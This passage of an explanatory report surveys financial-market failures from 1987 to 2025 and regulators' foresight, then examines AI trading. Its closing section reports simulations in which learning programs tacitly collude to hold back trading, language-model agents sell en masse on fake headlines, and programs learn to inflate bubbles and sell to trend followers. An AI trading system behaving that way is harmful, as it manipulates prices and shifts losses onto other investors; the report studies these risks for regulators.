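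The market-wide breaker failed that morning for a different reason. Many New York shares opened late, and the official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for them, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. A calculation from live prices gave 8 per cent, enough for a halt. The same fault had misled arbitrageurs on the morning of 19 October 1987, and it went unnoticed in a safeguard that depended entirely on the index.

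### Faulty orders after Knight

The market access rule did not end costly errors by brokers. On 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's loss, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned provisional option orders into live ones priced at $1. The firm sent about 16,000 orders in less than an hour, and about 1.5 million contracts traded. Staff had lifted some of the automatic blocks by hand. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which cut the firm's loss to about $38 million from a possible $500 million. In 2015 Goldman paid a $7 million penalty for breaking the rule.

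In Shanghai four days earlier, a faulty program at Everbright Securities had sent orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares, of which 7.3 billion yuan traded. The main index jumped almost 6 per cent within minutes. The program ran outside the firm's risk controls, much as Knight's router had. Everbright sold index futures to protect itself before telling the public what had happened, and the regulator fined it 523 million yuan for insider dealing.

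Europe's worst case came after it had adopted comprehensive rules. Since January 2018, firms there have had to check orders automatically, test their algorithms and keep a "kill" function that cancels every open order. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let $189 billion through to an execution algorithm. The screen had produced 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and was able to dismiss them all.

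Citigroup's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024. The checks worked in part, since most of the order never left the bank. The algorithm also spread the sale over time, which gave the trader a chance to stop it. A firm-wide limit that no individual could override would have rejected the whole order. Such a limit was also the most important control missing at Knight.

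### Exchanges that stopped by accident

On 22 August 2013, trading in every Nasdaq-listed share stopped for about three hours. Repeated connection attempts by another exchange had flooded the system that collects and publishes prices, and a software flaw kept the backup from taking over. The SEC had relied on voluntary standards since 1989, and this failure added to the pressure for binding ones. Regulation SCI, adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges to plan capacity, test systems with their members, keep a backup site some distance away and tell the SEC promptly about serious failures.

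Technical failures continued. In January 2023 an employee's mistake left a backup system required by Regulation SCI running overnight at the New York Stock Exchange. As a result, the exchange's computers treated the next trading day as already under way and skipped the opening auction for many stocks. Prices swung wildly, and the exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades in 251 stocks. The exchange stayed open, however, and trading was normal within the hour.

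Regulation SCI does not cover brokers or futures exchanges. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. On 27 November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading at CME, the main American futures exchange, for more than ten hours. CME reportedly did not switch to its backup site because it expected a short interruption. The CFTC's rules already required such a site, so the weak point was the decision about when to use it.

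### Markets without the same halts

The flash crash pattern also appeared in markets that the SEC's share-trading reforms did not cover. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds moved within a 37-basis-point range but closed only 6 basis points below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer. Much of the move came between 9.33 and 9.45 am. The SEC's *Release of Joint Staff Report on October 15, 2014* (2015) describes record volume, a rapid price move and reversal, and a loss of liquidity. Five agencies studied the event and found no single cause.

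On 7 October 2016, sterling fell about 9 per cent against the dollar early in the Asian trading day and soon recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements' *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) pointed to the quiet hour, stop-loss orders, and selling by firms that were hedging options. The last two are versions of the forced selling of 1987. The Financial Conduct Authority's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* later reported that British data showed dealers had made the fall worse by leaving the market. A pause in sterling futures trading in Chicago may have added to this, because some dealers used the futures price as a guide for their own quotes.

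The most severe recent cascade was in cryptocurrency, where exchanges share no common trading halt or price bands. On 10 October 2025, after Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of positions that customers had taken with borrowed money. The forced sales worked much like the margin calls of 1929. Some small tokens briefly traded near zero on Binance, the largest exchange.

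Bonds and currencies were becoming more automated during the same years, which could alone explain the timing, so it doesn't show that the share-market rules pushed these harms elsewhere. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) described the event as the latest in a series that was reaching more markets. But the comparison does suggest that the bands helped somewhat, since large companies' shares have had nothing like the one-cent trades of 2010 while the bands were working.

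Futures were a partial exception, because exchanges such as CME had their own halts. In 2015 the CFTC proposed making automated traders register, test their programs and limit their orders. Firms objected most strongly to a provision that would have let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. The agency dropped the plan in 2020 and adopted three general principles for exchanges instead. So no American rule dealt directly with the newest part of the flash crash, a program that sells faster as other people trade more.

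### The record that arrived late

After the flash crash, regulators needed almost five months to reconstruct an afternoon's trading. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track each order from the customer through every broker and venue. The SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016, but the exchanges missed the first reporting deadline a year later and replaced the contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting share orders to the database in June 2020, almost eight years after the SEC's decision.

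The delay limited what the SEC's economists could learn about the events of August 2015. Five years after the flash crash, Gerig and Murphy were working from public data that did not identify traders. They could describe what had happened to hundreds of funds but not who had sold or who had stopped buying. They wrote that more data might link the surge in volume and the loss of liquidity to particular participants.

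The database now holds the orders, but disputes over its cost and customers' privacy have continued. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the database's cost, which had grown to more than $200 million a year.

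## Why did foreseen harms happen anyway?

The table lists each danger with the earliest warning from a regulator, an exchange or a member of Congress. The lag is the time from that warning to the adoption of a rule aimed at the danger.

| Danger | Earliest official warning | Level of foresight before the harm | Date of harm | Date of rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling that cascades between futures and shares | March 1987, SEC staff | Describing the mechanism | 19 October 1987 | October 1988, circuit breakers | 19 months |
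| No quick record of who traded | February 1987, SEC commissioner Cox | Describing the problem | 6 May 2010, almost five months to reconstruct | July 2012, audit trail | 25 years |
| Overloaded exchange computers | 1989, GAO and SEC | Describing the mechanism | 22 August 2013, Nasdaq outage | November 2014, Regulation SCI | 25 years |
| Dealers avoiding odd eighths | None | Silent | Early 1990s | 1996, rules on displaying orders | No warning |
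| Brokers' runaway orders | 2002, New York Stock Exchange | Rule in force | 1 August 2012, Knight | November 2010, market access rule | 8 years |
| Fast market makers withdrawing | September 2009, Senator Kaufman | Asking about it | 6 May 2010 | June 2010, halts in single shares | 9 months |
| A program that sells faster as volume rises | None | Silent | 6 May 2010 | None | No warning |

Every rule in the table followed a failure that made the news. Regulators introduced circuit breakers a year after the 1987 crash, single-share halts a month after the flash crash, and Regulation SCI 15 months after Nasdaq's outage. The SEC had proposed the market access rule before the flash crash, but Markets Media reports that the crash sped up the agency's work on it. Earlier warnings seem to have influenced what the rules required, but the timing of the rules depended on the failures.

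### One market, two agencies

David Ruder favoured a trading halt in October 1987, but the SEC could not order it alone because it had to cover futures, which the CFTC regulated. Exchanges also limited holdings of each product separately, so one investor could hold several billion dollars of contracts that served the same purpose. Ruder suggested a single limit on each investor's combined holdings of index options and futures, but that also required both agencies to act.

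The SEC had a chance to avoid this problem in the 1970s, when the Ford administration offered it authority over futures. Former officials recall that the commissioners turned the offer down because they knew nothing about pork bellies. Later attempts to merge the SEC and the CFTC failed, partly because the Senate's Agriculture Committee would have lost its oversight of the CFTC.

The split also made it harder to learn from failures. The agencies reached opposite conclusions about October 1989 from essentially the same data, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC And CFTC Reports Clash Over October's Black Friday*.

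Divided powers do not seem to have been the main cause of delay, since regulators were no faster to deal with dangers within one agency's territory. The SEC alone was responsible for the stock exchanges' computers, yet a binding rule took 25 years. Circuit breakers needed cooperation between New York and Chicago, and they were in place within a year of the crash. The split helps explain why no coordinated halt existed on 19 October 1987, but it explains little else in the table.

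### Waiting for proof

In February 1987, just after Representative Dingell accused the SEC of hiding behind its studies, Cox said the agency should collect more detailed data so that any action would rest on "proper theory and valid observations of a problem". His position was reasonable at the time, because the obvious remedies would have restricted trades that saved pension funds money.

Nobody could meet his standard, even after the crash. In February 1988 the SEC's staff produced a 900-page report and still could not say precisely why prices had fallen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash*. The CFTC (1988) maintained that the cascade theory described "at most a short-term and limited technical realignment" of prices. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers that October anyway. Regulators evidently did not need to know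 the cause to act. The crash had shown that the market could lose more than a fifth of its value in a day while its order systems jammed.

### Comfort from the last crisis

Cox was also reassured by the market falls of September 1986 and January 1987. He thought traders had learned to buy after a drop, and he cited the manufacturer Owens-Illinois, which bought back its own shares in September after they lost about 6 per cent. Ruder reported that SEC staff saw the January fall as a brief correction after the Dow had risen 250 points in three weeks.

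Both men may have been right about those days, but a feedback loop that is harmless at one size can be dangerous at a larger one. Suppose that in 1986 each 1 per cent fall led to forced sales that pushed prices down another 0.1 per cent. A 10 per cent fall would then have grown to about 11.1 per cent, and investigators would have found that the loop added little. The money under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. With four times the forced selling and no more buyers, each 1 per cent fall would have led to another 0.4 per cent, and the same 10 per cent fall would have grown to about 16.7 per cent. If the starting figure had been 0.25 per cent, it would have quadrupled to 1 per cent, and prices would have kept falling until new buyers appeared.

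The SEC reasoned similarly in January 2010, when it took comfort from how well share trading had held up in the turmoil of autumn 2008. In both cases officials had evidence that the market had survived one shock, but none about how it would handle a shock of a different speed or size.

### Weeks to reconstruct a day

Ruder said it had taken weeks to work out who had traded what in September 1986 and January 1987, and that the SEC was working with the exchanges on routine records. In 2010 the same job took almost five months, because the market had become much faster and the records had not kept up.

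Regulators often described how a harm could happen without estimating how large it could be, because they had poor data. That is a weaker excuse for 1987, when the SEC or CFTC could have estimated how much portfolio insurers were likely to sell by asking a handful of firms.

Regulators also learned of too few near misses. In March 2010 the Chicago Fed pointed out that many algorithmic errors might never become public, because high-frequency firms were often privately held and had no customers. An agency that counted only reported errors would underestimate the danger.

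A review for the UK government proposed a different remedy, a national system that would simulate financial markets on the scale of weather forecasting to find possible failures before they happened. The volume feedback of 6 May 2010 is a good candidate for this method because no regulator had warned of it and a few lines of arithmetic can reproduce it.

### Opposition, and compliance on paper

Critics usually blame industry opposition. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* concludes from health and environmental cases that a lack of political will seemed to matter more than a lack of trusted information. The agency's *More or less precaution?* blames, among others, vested interests worried about short-term costs.

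In financial markets, opposition seems to have mattered most when no group of firms stood to gain from a rule. Most of the letters that Senator Kaufman's staff read in 2010 asked the SEC to leave the markets alone, yet the commissioners adopted the market access rule unanimously less than ten months after proposing it. Brokers that already checked their customers' orders had reason to welcome a rule that slowed orders at other brokers. No group of firms clearly stood to gain from the CFTC's 2015 proposal on automated futures trading, which the agency later abandoned. Regulators also had to consider competition from abroad. The Chicago Fed warned that strict limits in one country might drive fast traders to another.

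A rule does not help much if firms follow only its wording. Brokers were at first unsure what the market access rule required, according to Markets Media, because it described the SEC's expectations only in general terms. Knight listed its controls, confirmed that they worked as designed and certified that it complied. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, note that Europe's rules similarly demand "suitable" controls and "appropriate" tests without saying what would qualify, so a firm could comply without making the market any safer.

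Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and studied one London firm, Tyler Capital, in detail. In 2018 Tyler hired a law firm to stage a market disaster caused by Tyler's own trading system, followed by a mock lawsuit. Staff had to switch off some safeguards to make the disaster possible. The lawyers judged the protections extremely strong, but Tyler still tightened its monitoring. Tyler was in effect asking what would happen if its system went wrong, a question Knight never asked about its order router. Tyler let the researchers name it and probably does more than most of its competitors, so its example shows what a firm can do under a vague rule rather than what firms usually do.

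### Disasters that incubate

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters incubate, often for years. Events that conflict with people's beliefs about what is safe pile up unnoticed until something triggers the disaster. The article *Barry Turner* lists his reasons why people miss these events, including rigid beliefs, poor handling of information, a reluctance to fear the worst, and "decoy" problems that draw attention away from bigger ones.

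Knight fits this theory well. The faulty program sat unused on its servers for nine years, the change that made it dangerous dated from 2005, and nobody acted on 97 e-mails on the morning of the loss. The decoy also has a parallel in 1987, in the "triple witching" days. Regulators had spent a year calming them, and Ruder discussed them for several pages of his speech, saying it was too soon to call the problem solved, before he turned to the cascade.

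But Turner counted only events that people had not noticed or had misunderstood. If the sole cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to call the result an accident. His theory therefore fits Knight's forgotten code better than the cascade of 1987, which the SEC's staff had described seven months earlier. It also suggests that better reporting would have prevented the harm, but reporting was not the main problem in the cascade.

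### Getting used to small failures

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In her account of the "normalization of deviance", as the political scientist Chris Ansell summarises it in *Disaster Incubation*, groups gradually build working cultures that accept or overlook certain risks. Under her theory, we would expect a run of small, known failures before a large one, with people growing less worried about them.

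Nasdaq alone granted thousands of requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008, which made mistaken orders look like a clerical nuisance. Exchanges left SEC inspectors' recommendations unanswered for years. The futures broker MF Global had removed trading limits to speed up its orders. In February 2008 a rogue trader there lost $141.5 million outside normal hours, and the Chicago Fed named the missing limits as one of the breakdowns in the firm's controls.

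The theory explains October 1987 less well. Portfolio insurance was a recent strategy, and nobody had set a standard for it that insurers could relax.

### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody expects and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

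Min and Borch apply the theory to the flash crash. Trading firms compare the fast data they buy from each exchange with the slower public feed, and treat a mismatch as a sign of bad data. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange's own feeds were about 0.008 seconds late, but for some shares the prices it sent to the public feed were more than 20 seconds late on average. Many firms' systems detected the mismatch and stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. The two agencies' staffs did not think these pauses played a dominant role, but Eric Aldrich, Gregory Laughlin and Joseph Grundfest later argued that the data problem was a critical part of the crash.

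The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Min and Borch quote, called this "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" with potentially damaging collective results. A supervisor who inspected the firms one at a time would probably have praised the data checks. In *From Risks to Second-order Dangers in Financial Markets*, Holzer and Millo (2004) had made a similar argument about 1980s program trading. They use "second-order dangers" to mean the unintended by-products of managing risk, which arise when many people protect themselves in similar ways. Portfolio insurance is a clear case, because each fund bought it for safety.

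If Perrow is right about markets, regulators can foresee that such accidents will happen but not which ones or when, and earlier rules would have helped only if they slowed the market down or loosened the links within it. Researchers cited by Min and Borch counted an average of about 14 very small flash crashes every trading day, which fits the theory. However, the price bands for single shares have mostly worked, which counts against the theory's more pessimistic version. Knight's loss was not a normal accident, because a firm-wide limit would have stopped it within minutes. Perrow himself thought that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure.

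Tyler Capital's experience shows how little time even a careful firm has when something goes wrong. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that carried the firm's data, although the cable company had laid them far apart in case one failed. The trading program ran on a computer beside the exchange's in Illinois, so it kept trading normally while the staff in London could no longer watch it closely. They followed a prepared procedure to switch it off, but this took almost 30 minutes, and Knight had lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

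Min and Borch think careful firms are not enough and want stronger duties on market makers to keep trading. At the London Stock Exchange, market makers in derivatives need to be present for only half of a normal day. Amsterdam's rules also excuse them in extreme volatility. Regulators have limited the damage when market makers leave, but the danger Kaufman raised in 2009 remains.

### Too early to know, too late to change

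In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to control but nobody knows enough about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on it that control is slow and expensive.

The Office of Technology Assessment faced the first half of this dilemma in 1990, when it advised Congress that there was too little experience with fully electronic markets to impose particular technologies. Twenty years later, high-frequency firms accounted for about half of American share trading, and no regulator could realistically have brought back the specialists. Min and Borch think a return to trading at human speed is highly unlikely.

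The second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of late control, was less severe than Collingridge's account suggests. Exchanges introduced single-share halts within weeks of the flash crash without dismantling anything. Collingridge advised choosing measures that are easy to correct, and most market rules have been. The thresholds for market-wide halts have changed several times, and the SEC (2026) has proposed amending the market access rule. Late control worked tolerably well for rules that could be added to the existing market, but badly for anything that required a different market.

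### A hundred warnings and ten harms

These explanations all assume that regulators should have acted on the warnings. One argument for waiting is that warnings are very easy to issue. Fear of blame may also lead people to issue more of them. Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) observes that organisations tend to ignore warnings, but that a climate of blame encourages frequent but often less meaningful responses.

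Suppose officials issue 100 warnings, and the only harms that follow are ten they had warned about. Investigators who start from the harms will find a warning behind each one and conclude that officials had perfect foresight, although any one warning had only a 10 per cent chance of coming true. The table at the start of this section has the same defect. Its rows begin with harms, so it leaves out the fears that trading would move to Tokyo or that a virus would shut the exchanges. Perrow made this complaint about accident investigations, which do not examine similar systems that did not fail.

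A 10 per cent chance of harm can still justify a rule if the harm is large enough. Suppose a rule against each danger costs $20 million and always works, so that acting on all 100 warnings costs $2 billion. If each of the 10 harms prevented would have cost $100 million, the rules save $1 billion, which is less than they cost. If each would have cost $500 million, a little more than Knight lost, they save $5 billion. An official cannot tell these cases apart without an estimate of the harm's size, which is why the fourth level of foresight matters so much. Of the warnings in the table, only the one about runaway orders came with such an estimate before the harm.

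Officials can also improve the odds by sorting warnings according to how detailed they are. Suppose 20 of the 100 warnings set out a mechanism step by step, and eight of the ten harms come from those 20. Each detailed warning then has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and each of the others 2.5 per cent. Rules against the 20 alone would cost $400 million and save $800 million, even assuming the smaller harms. Nobody has counted how often detailed warnings about markets came true, so the real figures could be less favourable. By the same principle, Ruder's warning of a cascade would still deserve more weight than Kaufman's long list of complaints.

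In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner offer evidence that false alarms are rarer than critics suppose. Among 88 health and environmental cases that people had cited as needless regulation, they found only four genuine false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. This is useful evidence about rules, but it does not settle how often warnings are false, because the study counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later science gave high confidence that there was no harm. Alarms that governments ignored, as they did most market warnings, did not count.

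Delay also had benefits. Spreads on small trades fell by 8 cents between the 1990s and the 2000s, which saved an investor who bought and then sold 500 shares about $40. If Congress had stopped trading from becoming more automated in 1990 on the grounds that nobody knew the risks of electronic markets, investors would have lost much of that saving. Automation was not the only reason spreads fell, but this is still a fair argument against stopping a technology because of a general worry.

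It is a much weaker argument against narrow rules. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last part of the market access rule, which took effect in November 2011. The new checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Market makers then had more time to update their prices and lost less to faster traders, and they passed the whole benefit on to other investors as lower trading costs. On this evidence, waiting for that rule had cost investors money. Yet on the day the provision took effect, Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, warned that the rule could create a two-tier market and cause "significant damage" (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*).

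## Is trading by today's AI systems creating risks that markets have not seen?

Two kinds of AI are now entering the markets. Some are trading programs that learn their strategy by trial and error instead of following written rules. Others are agents built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, that read the news and decide what to buy and sell. Researchers have proposed three ways such systems could harm other investors. Programs could learn to keep prices uncompetitive without any agreement, many firms could act alike because they use the same models, and programs could learn to create price bubbles and sell near the top. The evidence for all three comes almost entirely from simulations, so regulators have a chance to act before any harm occurs.

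### Who uses AI to trade

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest American money managers. Seventy-five disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Small investors have AI agents too. According to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses a machine-learning program to set how long certain orders wait before they can trade.

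None of this shows what share of trading decisions AI makes. A firm that discloses using AI may only use it to summarise company reports, and many accounts run by AI agents may hold very little money. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, thought in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI agents "in a manner that would present systemic risk", according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026).

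### Rules that nobody wrote

The program that sold futures on 6 May 2010 had a fixed rule to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume at any price, so anyone who knew its settings could have predicted its orders. The designers of a learning program instead choose a goal, usually profit, and a list of possible actions, and the program finds a strategy by trying them. The strategy is stored as a large set of learned numbers, so reading the code does not reveal it, and it can change whenever the program retrains. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that the usual practice of validating a model once, before its first use, therefore does not work for such programs.

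Much of the research uses a simple method called Q-learning. For every situation, the program keeps an estimate of how much profit each possible order will bring, now and later. After each trade, it moves the estimate for the order it chose slightly towards a new figure, which is the profit just made plus most of the best estimate for the next situation. In the best-known experiments, it moves the estimate 1 per cent of the way and counts 95 per cent of the best next estimate. At first the program often picks orders at random, to try them all. Later it almost always picks the order with the highest estimate.

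### Holding back without an agreement

Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its price, only two traders know this, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Price rises by | Profit per share | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $1,800 |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $4.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

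The two traders earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more. People who sell the shares lose more when the traders hold back, because the price stays $6 below the true value instead of $4.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market of this type. The programs traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random, investors who responded only to the price, and a market maker who set the price after seeing the total orders. The programs could not communicate. In each period, each program chose one of 15 order sizes based only on what the asset was worth then and on its value and price in the previous period.

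The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times. When there were few random orders, the programs made on average about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, which put their profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. In the invented example, each trader would make $1,750 instead of $1,600.

The programs reached this result in steps. Both began by trading aggressively, because large orders earned the most while the other program was choosing at random. When both traded aggressively, the price moved close to the true value and left little profit, so the programs' estimates of what aggressive orders would earn fell. Eventually, cautious orders had the higher estimate whenever the last price move had been moderate. Both programs then traded cautiously, which kept the next price move moderate, so the pattern continued. After a large price move, aggressive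 orders still had the higher estimate, so both programs went back to them. This worked like a punishment for abandoning cautious trading, although neither program contained an instruction to punish.

To test this explanation, the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less, after which they returned to holding back. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. Within the simulation, these results are strong evidence that the programs sustained the arrangement by responding to past prices.

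In a market with many random orders, a program can learn little from the price about what the other program did. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively in this market, the other did not react. The programs traded cautiously for a different reason. Suppose a program's estimated value is 100 for an aggressive order and 99 for a cautious one. A burst of random buying turns an aggressive order into a loss of 300, and its estimate drops to about 97. The program switches to the cautious order, and once it stops experimenting, it has no new results from the aggressive order to correct the low estimate. A lucky gain of 300 has no such lasting effect. It would raise the estimate to about 103, but the program would keep using the order, and ordinary results would gradually correct the estimate.

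The researchers call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. This is a good objection to the second route, in which each program trades too cautiously. It is weaker against the first, because the programs responded to a breach much as members of a cartel would.

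A greater difficulty is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period a second, even 20 million would take more than three years of trading. Firms can train programs faster in simulated markets, but the programs would then practise against simulated rivals instead of the ones they will meet. The two programs in the main experiment were also identical, and the extra profit shrinks as more informed traders join the market.

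Simulated traders did less well in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025). AI traders that learned at the same time disturbed prices with their experiments, so each learned less and earned less than a trader who already understood the market. Liquidity worsened in both studies, so other investors may pay more to trade whether or not the programs learn to restrain their trading.

Nobody has shown that this happens in real markets. Goldstein (2026), presenting the research at the European Central Bank's annual forum, said that a lack of data made it hard to study real trading, which was one reason for using simulations.

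The first route is a known kind of harm. Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide in the early 1990s partly because the screen showed who had offered a better price. But investigators proved that case partly with dealers' phone calls, and trading programs don't make phone calls. Dou and colleagues point out that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so collusion by programs falls largely outside it. The second route is probably a new kind of harm, because the extra profit comes from a learning error that rival programs share rather than from fear of retaliation. Hiding past prices would stop the first kind of collusion but not the second.

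### Many firms with the same model

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, who became chairman of the SEC the next year, argued that modern AI could make the financial system more fragile because many firms would rely on the same data and on models from a few suppliers. The quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007 had independently chosen similar shares. Firms using the same model might all sell the same share within a minute of a single news story, even if their portfolios were otherwise different.

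Wang and Saxena tested this with three language models from different companies. Each model held shares in a company and read a fake headline about it, and all three sold all their shares. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions as these models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In another test, which had no fake news but began with a fall like that of May 2010, agents that sold as prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 per cent to 17.3 per cent. The pause that American exchanges apply to single shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a headline. An automatic freeze on orders and fixed loss limits, which operated outside the language model, removed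 both effects.

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model's answer. Knight lacked a similar safeguard in 2012, when it had no automatic limit to block its faulty program's orders. But the seven designs with published code could not place real orders, so they may be weak evidence about the controls in commercial products.

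The size of the simulated crash depends heavily on how the agents sold. Each one sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. Real agents have different owners, instructions and schedules. The amount of money also matters. If Robinhood's 150,000 accounts held $5,000 each, the total would be $750 million, less than a fifth of the futures sale that set off the flash crash. That is not much when spread over thousands of large companies. But 400 agents with $5,000 each in one small company would have $2 million to sell, more than thirty times what the bids in the invented order book could absorb.

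Using different AI models may not add much variety. Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Other experiments, however, suggest that language models trade in different ways, with some keeping prices near the true value and others producing bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model agents knowingly joined bubbles in a simulated auction.

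Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two AI agents and found that the chance of both losing money at once rose from 39.2 per cent in calm conditions to 79.3 per cent under stress. But they chose how strongly a common influence acted on the agents, so the result illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is. Their real example of forced selling is a $45 billion fund where human managers chose the trades.

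This harm is already known, but it could become faster and larger. People believed the Emulex hoax in 2000, and funds have crowded into the same trades before. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, similarly expect AI in general to worsen existing weaknesses and make crises faster and more severe. However, shared models would weaken an important safeguard. A falling price normally attracts buyers who disagree with the sellers, and there will be fewer of them if most traders get their opinion from the same source.

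### Building a bubble and leaving it

The third harm depends on trend followers, investors who buy because a price is rising. Suppose a share is worth $100 and two speculators together buy 10,000 shares, which pushes the price to $105. Trend followers then push it to $112. When the speculators sell, the price drops to $107, and it later returns to $100. The speculators paid about $102.50 a share and received about $109.50, so they made about $70,000, while the trend followers took the losses.

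In 1990 the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in theory that well-informed speculators could profit by encouraging trend followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) extends their result to programs that learn.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, simulated programs that plan for how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Cooperation is harder here than in the earlier experiments. At the peak, each speculator gains by selling before the other. In the example, whoever sells the first 5,000 shares gets $12,500 more than whoever sells the last 5,000. And if one spoils the plan before a large bubble forms, the other has little means of punishing it. Dou's programs overcame both problems without communicating. When trend following was strong, they learned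 to create bubbles together, sell together and leave other traders with the losses.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji presented a related model at the Association of Financial Economists' session *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026). According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the learning programs in the model sometimes learned to ride a bubble together and sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier. The outcome depended on market conditions, and nobody yet knows which conditions real markets resemble.

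Groups of speculators have manipulated prices by building bubbles for at least a century. In the 1920s, organised "pools" bought a share to attract the public and then sold to them, and Congress banned the practice in 1934. The "momentum ignition" that the SEC described in 2010 is a faster version carried out by a single trader. The harm is therefore known, but an old safeguard would again be missing, because prosecutors in manipulation cases usually have to show what the trader intended. Michael Coscia's spoofing program was designed to cancel its large orders. If a program learned to build bubbles, nobody would have designed it to do so, and its owner might not know.

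Detection is difficult for a similar reason, since each order may look ordinary. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* concludes that regulators need tests that track prices over time. One such test compares the variance of price changes over longer and shorter periods. If the variance of two-day changes is more than twice that of one-day changes, rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls.

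### What regulators have said and done

Regulators described all three harms earlier than they described many of the dangers of electronic trading. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of regulators from large economies, warned in 2017 that if many firms relied on the same data and algorithms, one shock could affect them as if they were a single firm. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether their trading halts suited markets that AI had made faster.

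The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the danger behind Dou's bubbles in April 2025, almost a year before he presented his simulation, warning that a model might learn that periods of stress were profitable and act to cause them. The committee also warned that models might collude without their managers' knowledge, and Dou and colleagues report a similar warning from the SEC. These statements put regulators at the third level of foresight for all three harms, although their account of learned collusion was much less detailed than the simulations. Researchers rather than regulators seem to have identified the second route to collusion, through shared learning errors.

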